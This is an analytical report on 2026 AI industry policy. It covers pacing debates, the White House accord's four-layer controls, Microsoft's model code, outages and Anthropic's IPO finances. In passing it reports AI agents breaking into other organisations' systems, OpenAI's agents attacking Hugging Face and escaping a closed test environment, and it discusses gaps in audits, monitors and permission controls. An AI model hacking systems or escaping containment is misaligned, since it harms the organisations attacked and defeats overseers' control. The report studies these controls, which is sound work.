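Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts Amodei's motives much as Trump does but reaches the opposite conclusion. He agrees that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race while it prepared to sell shares to the public. In his newsletter, he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay that sale. OpenAI had put off its own to 2027, and Altman said the focus that year was on safety. Karpf therefore argues that the government should set the rules, not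 the industry. His argument weakens the case for letting labs pace themselves, as well as the case made by Huang and Zuckerberg, who wanted to leave each company to its own judgement.

The table compares the platform companies' positions in September 2026, with Anthropic's for reference.

| Company | Pacing | New law | Embedded evaluators | Concrete commitment | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
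| Anthropic (Amodei) | Proposed it | Wanted regulation of all US frontier companies | Proposed them | To admit evaluators, whatever others did | Amodei; The American Conservative |
| Alphabet/Google (Hassabis) | "The direction is correct" | Proposed an industry-wide standards body; named no law | No specific promise in his post | None in his post | Hindustan Times |
| Microsoft (Nadella) | Welcomed "deliberate pacing" | Named none | Welcomed the idea | To publish a code of conduct for MAI models for consultation | Raj; Hindustan Times |
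| Nvidia (Huang) | Opposed; voluntary for a lab that feels out of control | Not needed | Favoured independent testing, similar to an audit | None beyond not shipping products before they are ready | Business Standard; Soha; The Free Press Journal |
| Meta (Zuckerberg) | Implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary | Left risks to each company | No reported position | None reported | The Straits Times |
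| Amazon (spokesperson) | Did not endorse a slowdown | Wanted protections "in partnership with government"; named no law | Did not say | None | The Straits Times |

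## October to December 2026: The White House accord and what followed

On 29 September 2026, about two weeks after the platform companies had disagreed over the pace of AI development, President Trump hosted technology industry leaders for lunch at the White House. He and six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the six as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Amodei and Huang had publicly disagreed about slowing down that month, but both could sign because the accord does not limit how fast anyone builds AI.

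### What the signatories promised

The text starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes most of it. Zuckerberg and Huang had argued much the same in September. Companies that train and deploy frontier models then promise four layers of checks:

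1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should prevent models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
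4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside assessors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The clause on hacking reflected recent incidents in which models from at least four of the six signatories (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) had broken into other organisations' systems. Because the first layer covers training as well as deployment, it should apply to internal tests like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Huang therefore signed something broader than he had argued for in September, when he tied strict controls to preparing a product for customers.

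The promise of an outside audit is rather vague. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, so each company can choose its own. The auditor also checks whether the controls work as the company intended, and those intentions may be too modest. For example, if a lab's rule is to investigate an agent after 1,000 suspicious requests, an auditor could confirm that the alarm goes off at 1,000 without asking whether it should go off at ten. The accord's wording also doesn't guarantee the kind of access that Amodei wanted for embedded evaluators.

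Zuckerberg said the boards would independently review the auditors' reports, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. He controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes and can therefore decide who sits on its board. A committee of independent directors could still record a warning, but would find it very hard to overrule him.

The accord is not legally enforceable. Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. It also contains no penalties or timetable. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name an overseer and a committee of about ten people. The same day, he promised never to "stifle" the technology. Amodei told reporters that how to address the technology's risks was "still under discussion".

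The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. The draft federal bill of June 2026 already contained a stricter version of the third layer, backed by fines. Supporters of such a bill can now ask the signatories why they would object to being legally required to do what they have promised. The companies can reply that their promise makes a law unnecessary, as they could after the White House promises of 2023.

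### Zuckerberg's draft and the missing signatures

Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, summarises reports by Semafor and Politico, based on unnamed sources, that Zuckerberg had the idea for the accord and circulated a draft before the lunch. The idea came out of a conversation with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, at a state dinner for the Chinese president. Huang helped gather support, and he and administration officials helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico. Zuckerberg's authorship would explain why the opening principle is so close to his own position. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and that the whole industry could agree to it.

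Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch. Neither company appears to have signed since. Both had made voluntary promises to the White House in 2023, and both build their own models, so the accord would have applied to them directly.

Microsoft and Amazon's absence from the accord is weak evidence that they opposed it. Nadella had welcomed embedded evaluators two weeks earlier, and Amazon had called for rigorous testing. Amazon's guest was also not Andy Jassy, the chief executive who would have had to carry out the promises. But both companies remained free to choose their own controls, and both announced some over the next two months.

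Anthropic has taken the clearest step of any signatory by hiring Accenture as an outside evaluator. But it had promised to admit evaluators before the accord existed, so the accord probably didn't cause the hiring.

### Microsoft's code for its own models

Microsoft had published its draft code of conduct for MAI models on 14 September, the day after Nadella's post about pacing. *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, in The Indian Express, reports that the company had been working on the code for five or six months, so the work began before the Hugging Face attack. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called the attack "a warning shot" and described the code as a constitution of sorts for future models.

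The 37-page draft is mostly about how a model should behave. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, reports that models must not resist shutdown or hide their reasoning. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that a model should abandon a task it cannot finish within its rules. Models must also keep their reasoning and their messages to other agents within ordinary human understanding, so that people or automated monitors can follow what they are doing. This would help with a swarm like OpenAI's if someone reads the messages in time.

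ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that the code bars models outright from helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out offensive cyber operations, manipulating people on a large scale or claiming to be conscious.

Microsoft plans to test models on 15 basic behaviours, each divided into smaller traits that testers can score. In one test, a model has to stop a file transfer without undoing the completed part on its own initiative. In another, a user seeks an emotional bond, and the model has to be clear that it is artificial. InfoCom reports that the published examples are synthetic conversations generated with Microsoft's own MAI-Thinking-1 model. These can reveal flattery or false reassurance, but they show much less about how hundreds of agents behave when they work together for days. Microsoft apparently recognised this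 gap, because it asked the public how situations with several agents should affect the code.

Hennis (2026) notes in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that the code binds only Microsoft's own models, not those it hosts for others. The code therefore does not protect a customer who uses an OpenAI model through Azure, and it does not cover a large part of Microsoft's AI business.

### When would Microsoft stop?

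In December 2025 Suleyman told Bloomberg that Microsoft would not continue to develop a system that might run away from its makers. That was a stronger pledge than anything Nadella offered in September 2026, because it was about stopping development and did not depend on other companies doing the same. But Suleyman didn't say what evidence would show that a system might escape, or who at Microsoft would decide.

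The code only partly fills this gap. Microsoft would still decide when to shut down a model that never resists shutdown, and the accounts by InfoCom, ITPro and The Indian Express mention no test result that would oblige the company to do so. According to InfoCom, Microsoft rejects a race to an all-purpose superintelligence that could get around its safeguards, and accepts that its models may be less general, autonomous or capable as a result. This is the closest the code comes to pacing, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether Microsoft had given up capability for safety's sake or had failed to match its rivals.

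Suleyman set a different condition in a later post. Business Today's *‘Stop AI development if…’* reports that if consciousness began to emerge during training, he would call for everyone to stop AI development until they could design it out. He added that he had seen no evidence of conscious AI. He did not promise that Microsoft would stop alone. It would also be hard to know when the condition had been met. The code forbids models to claim consciousness, so a model trained on it should not report being conscious even if it were. Such reports are poor evidence anyway, since models learn to talk about feelings from human writing.

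Suleyman was more specific about cooperation, telling Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that coordination among labs would mean disclosing their models' capabilities to third parties. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams tend to take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. A third party that kept this information confidential could check whether labs were complying with a limit without revealing their capabilities to rivals.

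The consultation on the code lasted six weeks, until about 26 October. Microsoft planned to publish a revised version towards the end of the year and to use it for models from 2027, so it is too early to judge what the public's comments changed. Microsoft asked, among other things, how to "continue to accelerate progress" while keeping healthy safety constraints. Nadella had welcomed "deliberate pacing" the day before Microsoft published that question.

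### What the companies held back

On 17 November, before the revised code was due, Microsoft announced several new MAI models at its Ignite conference. It claimed that one, MAI Code 2, almost matched rival coding models at a fraction of the cost. It planned to offer another, built for cybersecurity, only to a limited group of customers, according to The Korea Times' *Microsoft unveils AI models for coding, cybersecurity as it takes on Anthropic* (2026). Suleyman called preventing harmful actions his top priority. He also described Microsoft's development process as "a hill-climbing machine" that improves performance and price together.

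Google had announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day after Pichai signed the accord, and restricted access at first. The restriction is weak evidence of caution. Although a staged launch lets a company find and fix problems among a small group of users before they reach everyone, Google was short of computing capacity for Argon and would probably have rationed it even if it were perfectly safe.

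Meta's delay of a Muse model is better evidence in one respect, because Zuckerberg gave safety and security as the reason, and Meta's test incident made that concern reasonable. But Meta itself judged that the model was not ready, and how much caution it showed depends on how long it waited and what it gave up. An outside auditor of the kind Meta promised in the accord could help confirm the reason for a future delay, if Meta let the auditor publish its findings.

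Delaying a model costs less than delaying a generation of data centres. Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president, said at a Wall Street Journal conference in November that every large cloud and data-centre company was considering whether it needed to build outside the United States. She called this a wise way of "hedging those investments", according to Hindustan Times' *She Brought Meta and Trump Together*. Voters had just approved local limits on data centres. Trump said the executives had agreed at the September lunch to win communities over by supporting schools or reducing energy costs. Building abroad would let the companies keep expanding if that failed, but Trump warned in November that the federal government would penalise those that did so.

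Google's other statements that autumn were more favourable to regulation. James Manyika, a senior Google executive, said that AI was too important not to regulate. This was close to Google's long-standing general position, and it left open the choice between a strong federal law and one that mainly overrides the states. Pichai said that the industry was still far from full recursive self-improvement. He and Amodei disagree about how much time is left to prepare, but their views may be closer than that remark suggests. AI can speed up research long before it can do the whole job without people, and Pichai himself had argued in October that the best models help to build their successors.

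### The November outages

Several technical failures then showed how much trouble rushing to fix software can cause, even without an attack. WSOC-TV's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) and PYMNTS's *Chase, Microsoft and FAA Meltdowns Hand AI Its Big Moment* describe the main ones, but give start dates for Microsoft's that are a day apart.

| Date in November | What failed | Explanation | Sources |
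|---|---|---|---|
| 11 or 12 | Microsoft 365, including Outlook, Teams and the Copilot assistant | A hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft began rolling out in the summer; over 80% of gateway servers stopped responding | WSOC-TV; PYMNTS |
| 13 | The Federal Aviation Administration's network, which stopped departures nationwide for over four hours | Replacement of a router | WSOC-TV; PYMNTS |
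| 16 | Transactions at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug | WSOC-TV; PYMNTS |
| 17 | Apple Music, the App Store and AppleCare | An internal update | WSOC-TV |
| 17 | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Failed during scheduled maintenance | WSOC-TV |

Microsoft was the only one of the five platform companies in the table. Like the government and the other companies, it maintained that there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures. (Attackers did breach an unclassified CIA system that month, according to an unnamed source.)

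Some experts doubted that this was coincidence. T.J. Marlin, who runs Guardrail Technologies, told the Los Angeles Times (*‘It’s not fine’*, 2026) that so many failures so close together were "statistically improbable" without a shared cause. Herbert Lin of Stanford thought it very unlikely that a common agent was behind them but could not rule it out. Patching could also be a shared cause, without any attacker. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, attributed the outages to many organisations patching old systems, and Senator Mark Warner said AI was finding flaws so quickly that everyone had to patch at once.

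Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, cites a Washington Sun report that bank executives and the NSA had privately told Congress the same thing. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, also finds that some patches for flaws discovered by AI caused system failures. This explanation fits the bank and the NSA better than Microsoft, whose defect dated from the summer. It may also fit JPMorgan's public reference to a software bug, since a hurried patch can introduce one.

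For example, if a bank's engineers can properly test 100 patches a week and AI tools reveal 300 flaws a week, the bank has to either leave 200 flaws open each week or install patches without enough testing. Both are risky, and the bank can't avoid choosing because others can use the same tools to find the same flaws. If stronger models arrived more slowly, engineers would have longer to catch up. This modest argument for pacing doesn't depend on anybody losing control of an AI.

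On 17 November, Microsoft instead presented its cybersecurity AI model as a way to help with the surge of newly discovered flaws. That could work if the model also writes and tests good patches, but if it mainly finds more flaws, it will add to the backlog of those waiting to be patched.

Nadella also announced an AI Transparency Initiative that day with more than 40 organisations, including Mastercard and Volvo Cars. According to Microsoft (2026), they will develop common standards that let a business reconstruct what an AI agent did between receiving a request and producing a result. The standards would apply to models from any provider, which makes the initiative broader in scope than the code of conduct. But a record of what an agent did is mainly useful afterwards, and the initiative would not limit what models can do or how quickly they improve.

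### Garman's case against relying on a kill switch

Matt Garman, chief executive of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, published a long blog post on AI safety on 23 November. He argued that companies should engineer systems "so that outcomes are controlled regardless of what's running inside them" (Bensinger, 2026, *Amazon's AWS CEO says engineering, not kill switches*). Jassy had likewise called cybersecurity a more immediate threat than AI's long-term dangers. Garman also urged customers to be bold in using AI (Moore, 2026, *'Get the foundation right'*).

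The main proposal is that an agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer. For example, an agent that answers questions about invoices might be able to read them but not pay them, even if the accountant using it can do both. The surrounding software enforces this limit, so it should work even when nobody understands why the agent tried to make a payment. Garman also wanted developers to stress-test these controls and monitor models continuously.

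This is sensible, and a business can do it without waiting for a treaty or a law, but it only works if the controls hold. OpenAI's agents got out of a closed test environment in July. Permissions can also fail when many agents take minor actions that are harmful in combination, or when the person in charge is an administrator who can change almost anything.

Garman compared a kill switch to a car's emergency brake, which nobody relies on as the main protection, though he still saw it as a last resort. American safety rules require cars to have a parking brake as well as ordinary brakes, so the comparison supports having a kill switch alongside other protections. Microsoft had made a similar case for AI safety brakes in 2023.

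According to Hindustan Times, Garman said that building responsible software might include halting production of new models, even though others release theirs without proper testing. He thus accepted that a company might have to hold back alone, whereas in September Amazon's spokesperson had stressed the risks of failing to act collectively. He did not commit Amazon to any test that would trigger a halt.

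Eight days later, Garman unveiled AWS Greenlight, which applies the same idea. It keeps customers' agents within rules that the agents cannot change, according to Faisal (2026), in *AWS re:Invent*. Amazon therefore had a commercial reason to present safety as a matter of engineered limits, though that doesn't make the limits less useful. Sam Altman of OpenAI joined Garman on stage at the event. Greenlight is for companies that deploy agents, and it would help with a lab's internal tests only if the lab chose to put its own agents under similar rules.

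## November 2026: What Anthropic's share prospectus disclosed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, four days before Garman published his post on AI safety. To sell them, the company had to publish a prospectus describing its finances, owners and risks. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so its figures are more reliable than most of what these companies tell the press. Anthropic had to disclose terms of its contracts with Amazon and Google that the public had known only in part, although competition regulators had examined earlier versions of the contracts.

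### What regulators had already found

In early 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered three investors in AI start-ups (Microsoft, Google and Amazon) and two start-ups (OpenAI and Anthropic) to hand over information about their partnerships. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, was looking for evidence that the investors demanded cloud spending, board seats or exclusive deals in return for investing, according to Axios' *FTC chair Khan* (2024). FTC staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

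Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google, so a large part of what the two companies invested came back to them as payments for cloud computing. One cloud company had claimed publicly that separate teams decided on the investment and the cloud contract. But an internal document from one of the cloud companies put a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for a partnership. Another document described the risk as limited, because the company could rent the machines to someone else or use them itself if the lab ran out of money.

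Formal control was weaker, since Amazon and Google reportedly held only non-voting shares in Anthropic. At least one agreement gave the investor advance notice of important decisions. The agreements differed in how exclusive they were. One lab could not release a new model through its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud.

The partnerships also gave the cloud companies a close view of the labs' work. Some received customer numbers and revenue figures, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. One company called its partnership a "bridge" until its own model could compete. The FTC blacked out most of the names, so outsiders can't tell which company wrote which document. These partnerships help the labs build faster, but they also help rivals catch up. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the leading team takes more risks when the second-best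 team is closer behind.

The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. According to the FTC, Khan said the partnerships could create lock-in, deprive start-ups of what they need to build AI and reveal sensitive information. Ferguson's (2025) *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* supported publishing the report but objected to its section on possible harms. He advised readers to skip that section or read it "with tremendous skepticism", because the study covered only three partnerships and the staff admitted they had not analysed the effect on competition. President Trump made him chairman three days later. The Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* was harsher, arguing that Khan had investigated for a year and found nothing disturbing. Ferguson's objection is fair, but it doesn't affect what the staff learned about the contracts,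 which he agreed was valuable.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority considered the narrower question of whether each partnership counted as a merger that it could investigate. In September 2024 it decided that Amazon's investment in Anthropic did not, because Anthropic's British sales and the companies' combined share of the market were too small. That November it found that Google had not acquired "material influence", the lowest level of control in British merger law, over Anthropic. It closed its review of Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2025, after almost 15 months. It thought Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not acquired actual control. Joel Bamford, who ran the authority's merger work, cautioned that this decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

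None of the three British reviews led to conditions on the deals. Merger law mainly concerns who controls a company, and these deals gave the investors money, customers and information while leaving control largely with the labs. After the reviews, Amazon and Google were free to make the same kind of deal with Anthropic on a far larger scale.

### Who owns what

The table shows where Amazon and Google stood after the offering, at the price of $83 a share.

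| Company | Stake | Shares | Value | Money invested so far | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | 1.94 billion | $161 billion | About $18 billion | Lichtenberg |
| Google | 13.4% | 1.77 billion | $147 billion | About $33 billion | Lichtenberg |

Two days before the listing, Anthropic still expected the two companies to own 14.7% and 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. The percentages probably fell because Anthropic sold more shares than it had planned. The higher price also meant Google's latest $10 billion bought fewer shares.

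Fortune valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, but if 14.6% of the shares were worth $161 billion, all of them were worth about $1.1 trillion. The larger figure presumably includes shares that employees and noteholders have a right to receive later.

Google spent that $10 billion in a private placement, a sale of shares to selected buyers, alongside Anthropic's public offering and at the same price. The placement raised $26 billion from seven companies: Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC. Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO* reports, citing TechCrunch, that Nvidia also took $10 billion. That leaves $6 billion for the other five. All seven earn money when labs build more computing capacity. Micron makes memory chips, for example, and TSMC manufactures processors for Nvidia and others. Some of the $26 billion will therefore return to the buyers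 as orders.

Google's share purchase in the placement reduced the amount it could later lend Anthropic. Under a March agreement, Google could buy up to $20 billion of convertible notes from Anthropic, minus whatever it spends in the placement, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*.

Amazon's exposure to Anthropic is larger than its 14.6% stake. It still holds convertible notes from its earlier investments, and if it converted all of them it would own about 3.48 billion shares, or 23.6% of the company. The extra shares would be worth roughly $128 billion at the offer price. Amazon can't convert the notes yet, because they allow conversion only while its stake is at or below 12%. It could have waived that cap for the offering but chose not to.

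Amazon holds 14.6% despite a cap of 12%, perhaps because the cap is calculated from a larger count of shares. A valuation of $1.5 trillion at $83 a share implies about 18 billion shares, and Amazon's 1.94 billion would be 10.7% of those. This explanation is a guess from the published totals, and the contract may define the cap in some other way.

The notes also account for most of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026. As Anthropic's value rose, so did the value of the shares it might have to give noteholders, and accounting rules treated that increase as an expense even though Anthropic spent no money on it. Anthropic's rising value also produced most of the $62.9 billion in gains that Amazon recorded on private investments in the first nine months of the year.

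The shares opened at $111.50, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Calls Anthropic’s Models ‘Great Products,’ Jassy Says ‘We’re Big Believers’*. At that price, Amazon's stake was worth about $55 billion more than at the offer price, and Google's about $50 billion more. Amazon could not sell, because it must keep its shares for six months to a year, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* reports. If Anthropic announced a slowdown in that period and investors disliked it, Amazon would have to hold its shares as the price fell.

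### Shares without votes

Amazon and Google hold Class N stock, which has no vote but carries the same claim on Anthropic's value as the Class A shares that the public bought. Class A shares have one vote each. Roughly 43% of Anthropic's shares have no vote. Amazon owns about a third of the Class N stock, and Google owns slightly less.

Three further classes, T, F and E, carry only control rights and have no financial value. Anthropic's seven co-founders keep control through a single special-class share, held by a company they set up. Without it they would have much less control. Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of Anthropic before the listing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

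Class N shares can turn into voting Class A shares when their owner sells them. A pension fund that bought some of Amazon's stake would get a vote that Amazon never had. This protects the founders against one very large shareholder without making the stock unattractive to other buyers.

Amazon also has no seat on Anthropic's board and no right to send an observer. It can't vote to replace Amodei for calling on the industry to slow down, or vote for a director who wants faster releases. The 2026 Anthropic deals plainly included only one of the three things Khan was looking for in 2024, which was the spending. They weren't exclusive, because Anthropic rented computing from several companies and sold Claude through the three largest cloud platforms.

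An investor's lack of a vote only partly protects a company from its influence. Microsoft had no vote on Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in November 2023 either, but it could offer jobs to OpenAI's staff. Anthropic depends less on any one company than OpenAI did then. If Amazon refused it more computing capacity, Google or Microsoft might supply some, though perhaps not quickly, because every provider is short of machines. Amazon has also promised up to $15 billion of financing in instalments that depend on computing capacity, so it can influence how fast Anthropic builds without taking part in board meetings.

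### Bills that fall due anyway

Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, and at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. It owes both sums "regardless of actual usage", and it can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon seriously breaches it. The Google minimum is about 40 times the commitment that the FTC listed in January 2025, and the Amazon minimum is about 28 times the one listed then.

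Spreading each sum evenly over its contract gives the average bill. The Google contract lasts 88 months and the Amazon contract 120:

- Google: $121.3 billion ÷ 88 = $1.38 billion a month, or $16.5 billion a year
- Amazon: $110 billion ÷ 120 = $0.92 billion a month, or $11.0 billion a year

Together, the contracts average $27.5 billion a year. That is about six times Anthropic's 2025 revenue, which was nearly $4.6 billion according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Anthropic could sign such contracts only because it expected to grow enormously.

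Anthropic's revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and $16.8 billion in just the quarter before the offering, according to NDTV Profit. At the later rate, six months of revenue would be $33.6 billion, and the minimum payments to Google and Amazon would equal 41% of that.

Suppose Anthropic expects its revenue to be 50% higher than that over the next six months, but it holds back a new model and revenue grows by only 10%. These growth rates are invented, and the bill is the average one.

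| Six months | Growth of 50% | Growth of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $50.4 billion | $37.0 billion |
| Minimum owed to Google and Amazon | $13.8 billion | $13.8 billion |
| Share of revenue | 27% | 37% |
| Left for everything else | $36.6 billion | $23.2 billion |

Slower growth reduces Anthropic's revenue by 27%, but it reduces what is left after paying Google and Amazon by 37%. If Anthropic instead paid them a fixed 27% of revenue, its bill would fall to about $10.1 billion, and they would bear $3.7 billion of the shortfall. Under the actual terms, their minimum income doesn't change, so Anthropic has to make up the money by selling more, cutting other costs or raising funds from investors.

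A pause on training would also leave Anthropic paying for machines it didn't need. If its use of the two clouds dropped to 60% of the minimum for six months, it would use $8.3 billion of computing and owe another $5.5 billion for computing it didn't use. The provider might even profit from the pause, if it could rent the idle machines to another customer and the contract gave Anthropic no credit for that. But if the contract lets Anthropic make up the missing usage later, pausing would cost it less.

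The averages also don't show the payment schedule, which matters a great deal to a company deciding when to slow down. Commitments like these usually start low because the data centres aren't ready yet. Suppose Amazon's minimum is $2 billion in the first year and rises by $2 billion each year, reaching $20 billion in the tenth. The total is still $110 billion, but the bill for six months is $1 billion in the first year and $10 billion in the last. On a schedule like that, a pause in 2027 would be far cheaper than one in 2035, unless revenue was growing even faster than the bill.

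The public offering and the placement together raised about $107 billion, enough to cover nearly four years of average payments to the two companies. Anthropic could therefore keep paying for these two contracts during a six-month pause. But Reuters reports that its long-term commitments to all suppliers rose from $54.6 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $417 billion by early 2026. Its investors also presumably expect it to spend the new money on growth.

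Anthropic's deal with SpaceX has no take-or-pay terms. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the promised capacity, more than its average minimum payments to Google and Amazon combined. Elon Musk has described SpaceX's agreements as short-term and said that either side can end them, so Anthropic could drop SpaceX's machines first if it slowed down. Musk has also acknowledged that demand could fall if governments severely restricted AI.

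Either side can cancel. Musk said he would stop supplying Anthropic if he thought its work was seriously harming the world, Asianet Newsable reports. This is an unusual power for the owner of a competing lab, even though he praised Anthropic's leaders the same week. The longer contracts protect Anthropic from a supplier changing his mind, and its fixed bills are partly payment for that protection.

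### The clouds' cut of Claude sales

Many businesses buy Claude through the cloud account they already have with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. This saves them from negotiating with another supplier and gives Anthropic access to three large sales forces.

Sales of this kind made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 47% in 2025 and about 44% in the first nine months of 2026. They came to roughly $2.16 billion in 2025, and Reuters calculated that the platforms kept about $351 million of that, or about 16%.

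The fee may have risen steeply since then. Lichtenberg cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's fees to these partners grew by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. The cloud partners brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in those months, or about $7.8 billion, so the increase alone equals about 35 cents per dollar of that revenue. Either the partners now keep a much larger share, or the fees cover more than marketplace sales.

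Unlike the rental contracts, resale exposes the cloud providers to some of the cost of a slowdown. In the example above, slower growth costs Anthropic $13.4 billion in sales. If 44% of those sales would have gone through the clouds, at a fee of 16% to 35%, the three providers together lose roughly $1 billion to $2 billion. So they would prefer Anthropic to keep releasing better models, although even at the higher fee they lose far less than Anthropic does.

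### Landlords who compete with their tenant

Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and warned that the resulting conflicts of interest were "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". It said that in a shortage, cloud providers might put their own needs, or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested", ahead of Anthropic's. That description fits Amazon, which owns part of OpenAI and also rents computing to it. The prospectus added that the providers can see Anthropic's prices and terms on their platforms, and might learn things that help their own models.

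Lawyers list every risk they can think of in this part of a prospectus, because investors can't easily sue over a risk the company disclosed, so a warning here is not evidence that anything has happened. The FTC's documents make this warning more credible, because they show that cloud companies had already received such information and that at least one planned to use it.

If a provider gave Anthropic fewer chips, Anthropic would slow down but the industry would not, because the chips would go to Gemini or OpenAI instead. The fear of losing capacity also gives Anthropic a reason to sign large contracts early. Anthropic then needs more revenue to pay for them, so the provider's conflict of interest can add to the pressure to grow.

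Lee Hepner, who writes for the newsletter BIG, is more worried about the market as a whole. *IPO Anthropic обнажило финансовую зависимость технологических гигантов друг от друга* (2026) summarises his argument that the technology giants' financial ties could spread one company's trouble to all the others, which critics of circular financing also fear. The article adds that such ties may weaken price competition, but that owning shares in a rival doesn't prove a company is deliberately avoiding competition with it.

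Google's 13.4% stake in Anthropic probably weakens competition only a little on its own. If Google won a customer from Anthropic and reduced Anthropic's profit by $100 million, Google's share of that loss would be $13.4 million. Google would still gain from competing if it earned more than that from the customer. If the customer had been buying Claude through Google Cloud, Google would also lose a resale fee, so the stake and the fee together weaken competition more than either does alone.

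### Profit, safety and Khan's objection

Anthropic, like OpenAI, is a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated purpose and the interests of people it affects. The directors may therefore choose a safer course that earns less, such as delaying a model, without having to show that the delay will benefit shareholders later. But the law does little to make them choose it, because only shareholders can sue over how the directors strike this balance, and most people who buy shares want the price to rise.

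The decision mostly rests with the founders and the directors. In 2023 Anthropic described a trust that would eventually choose most of the board and whose members have no financial stake in the company. The Next Web reports that the trust still helps govern the board, so the founders' special share may not let them act as they choose.

Several commentators doubt that this will be enough. The Week's *Anthropic* quotes Parmy Olson of Bloomberg, who compares Anthropic with Facebook after its 2012 listing. Mark Zuckerberg kept talking about connecting people, she writes, while Facebook introduced harmful ways to keep them scrolling. Her example also counts against relying on founder control, because Zuckerberg already held most of Facebook's votes in 2012 and shareholders could not have forced him to introduce these features. A founder may want growth for his own reasons, or need a high share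 price to keep his staff.

Jasmine Sun, writing in The New York Times, expects Anthropic to spend the proceeds on more computing so that it reaches recursive self-improvement before its rivals. In September, Amodei had asked the whole industry to limit the pace of recursive self-improvement. He had not promised to slow down alone, so spending the money this way would not break his word, but it would make him a less convincing advocate of restraint. His employees also have money at stake, and nearly all 5,300 of them are now millionaires, according to The Week.

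Khan, who left the FTC in 2025, told Axios in the week of the listing that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about, Lichtenberg reports. Anthropic had conceded much of this in its prospectus, but it also defended the arrangement there, arguing that the cloud companies let it reach customers on a scale that one company could hardly match. Andy Jassy said only that Amazon's leaders were "big believers in Anthropic".

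Khan is concerned about competition, but the usual remedies for weak competition would not necessarily make AI development more cautious. If a regulator forced Amazon and Google to sell their shares in Anthropic, they would no longer benefit as owners from its success, and both might compete with it harder. Anthropic would still owe them at least $231.3 billion for computing.

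## Do financial stakes explain the companies' positions?

Anthropic's minimum payments protect Amazon and Google from part of the cost of a slowdown, and neither company openly opposed one in September 2026. Nvidia, which depends on new chip orders, openly opposed a slowdown that month. This suggests the hypothesis that, across all five platform companies, the more a company's income depends on the total amount of computing sold, the more it opposes a slowdown.

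If companies that depend more on selling computing are more opposed to a slowdown, Nvidia should be the most opposed, since 93% of its revenue comes from data-centre products. Amazon, Microsoft and Google should come next, because they rent out computing but also earn money from shopping, software or advertising. Meta should object least, because it had no cloud business and mainly bought computing. The hypothesis fails if Meta objects more than the cloud providers do, or if a company becomes friendlier to a slowdown while its computing sales grow.

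### What a slowdown would cost each kind of company

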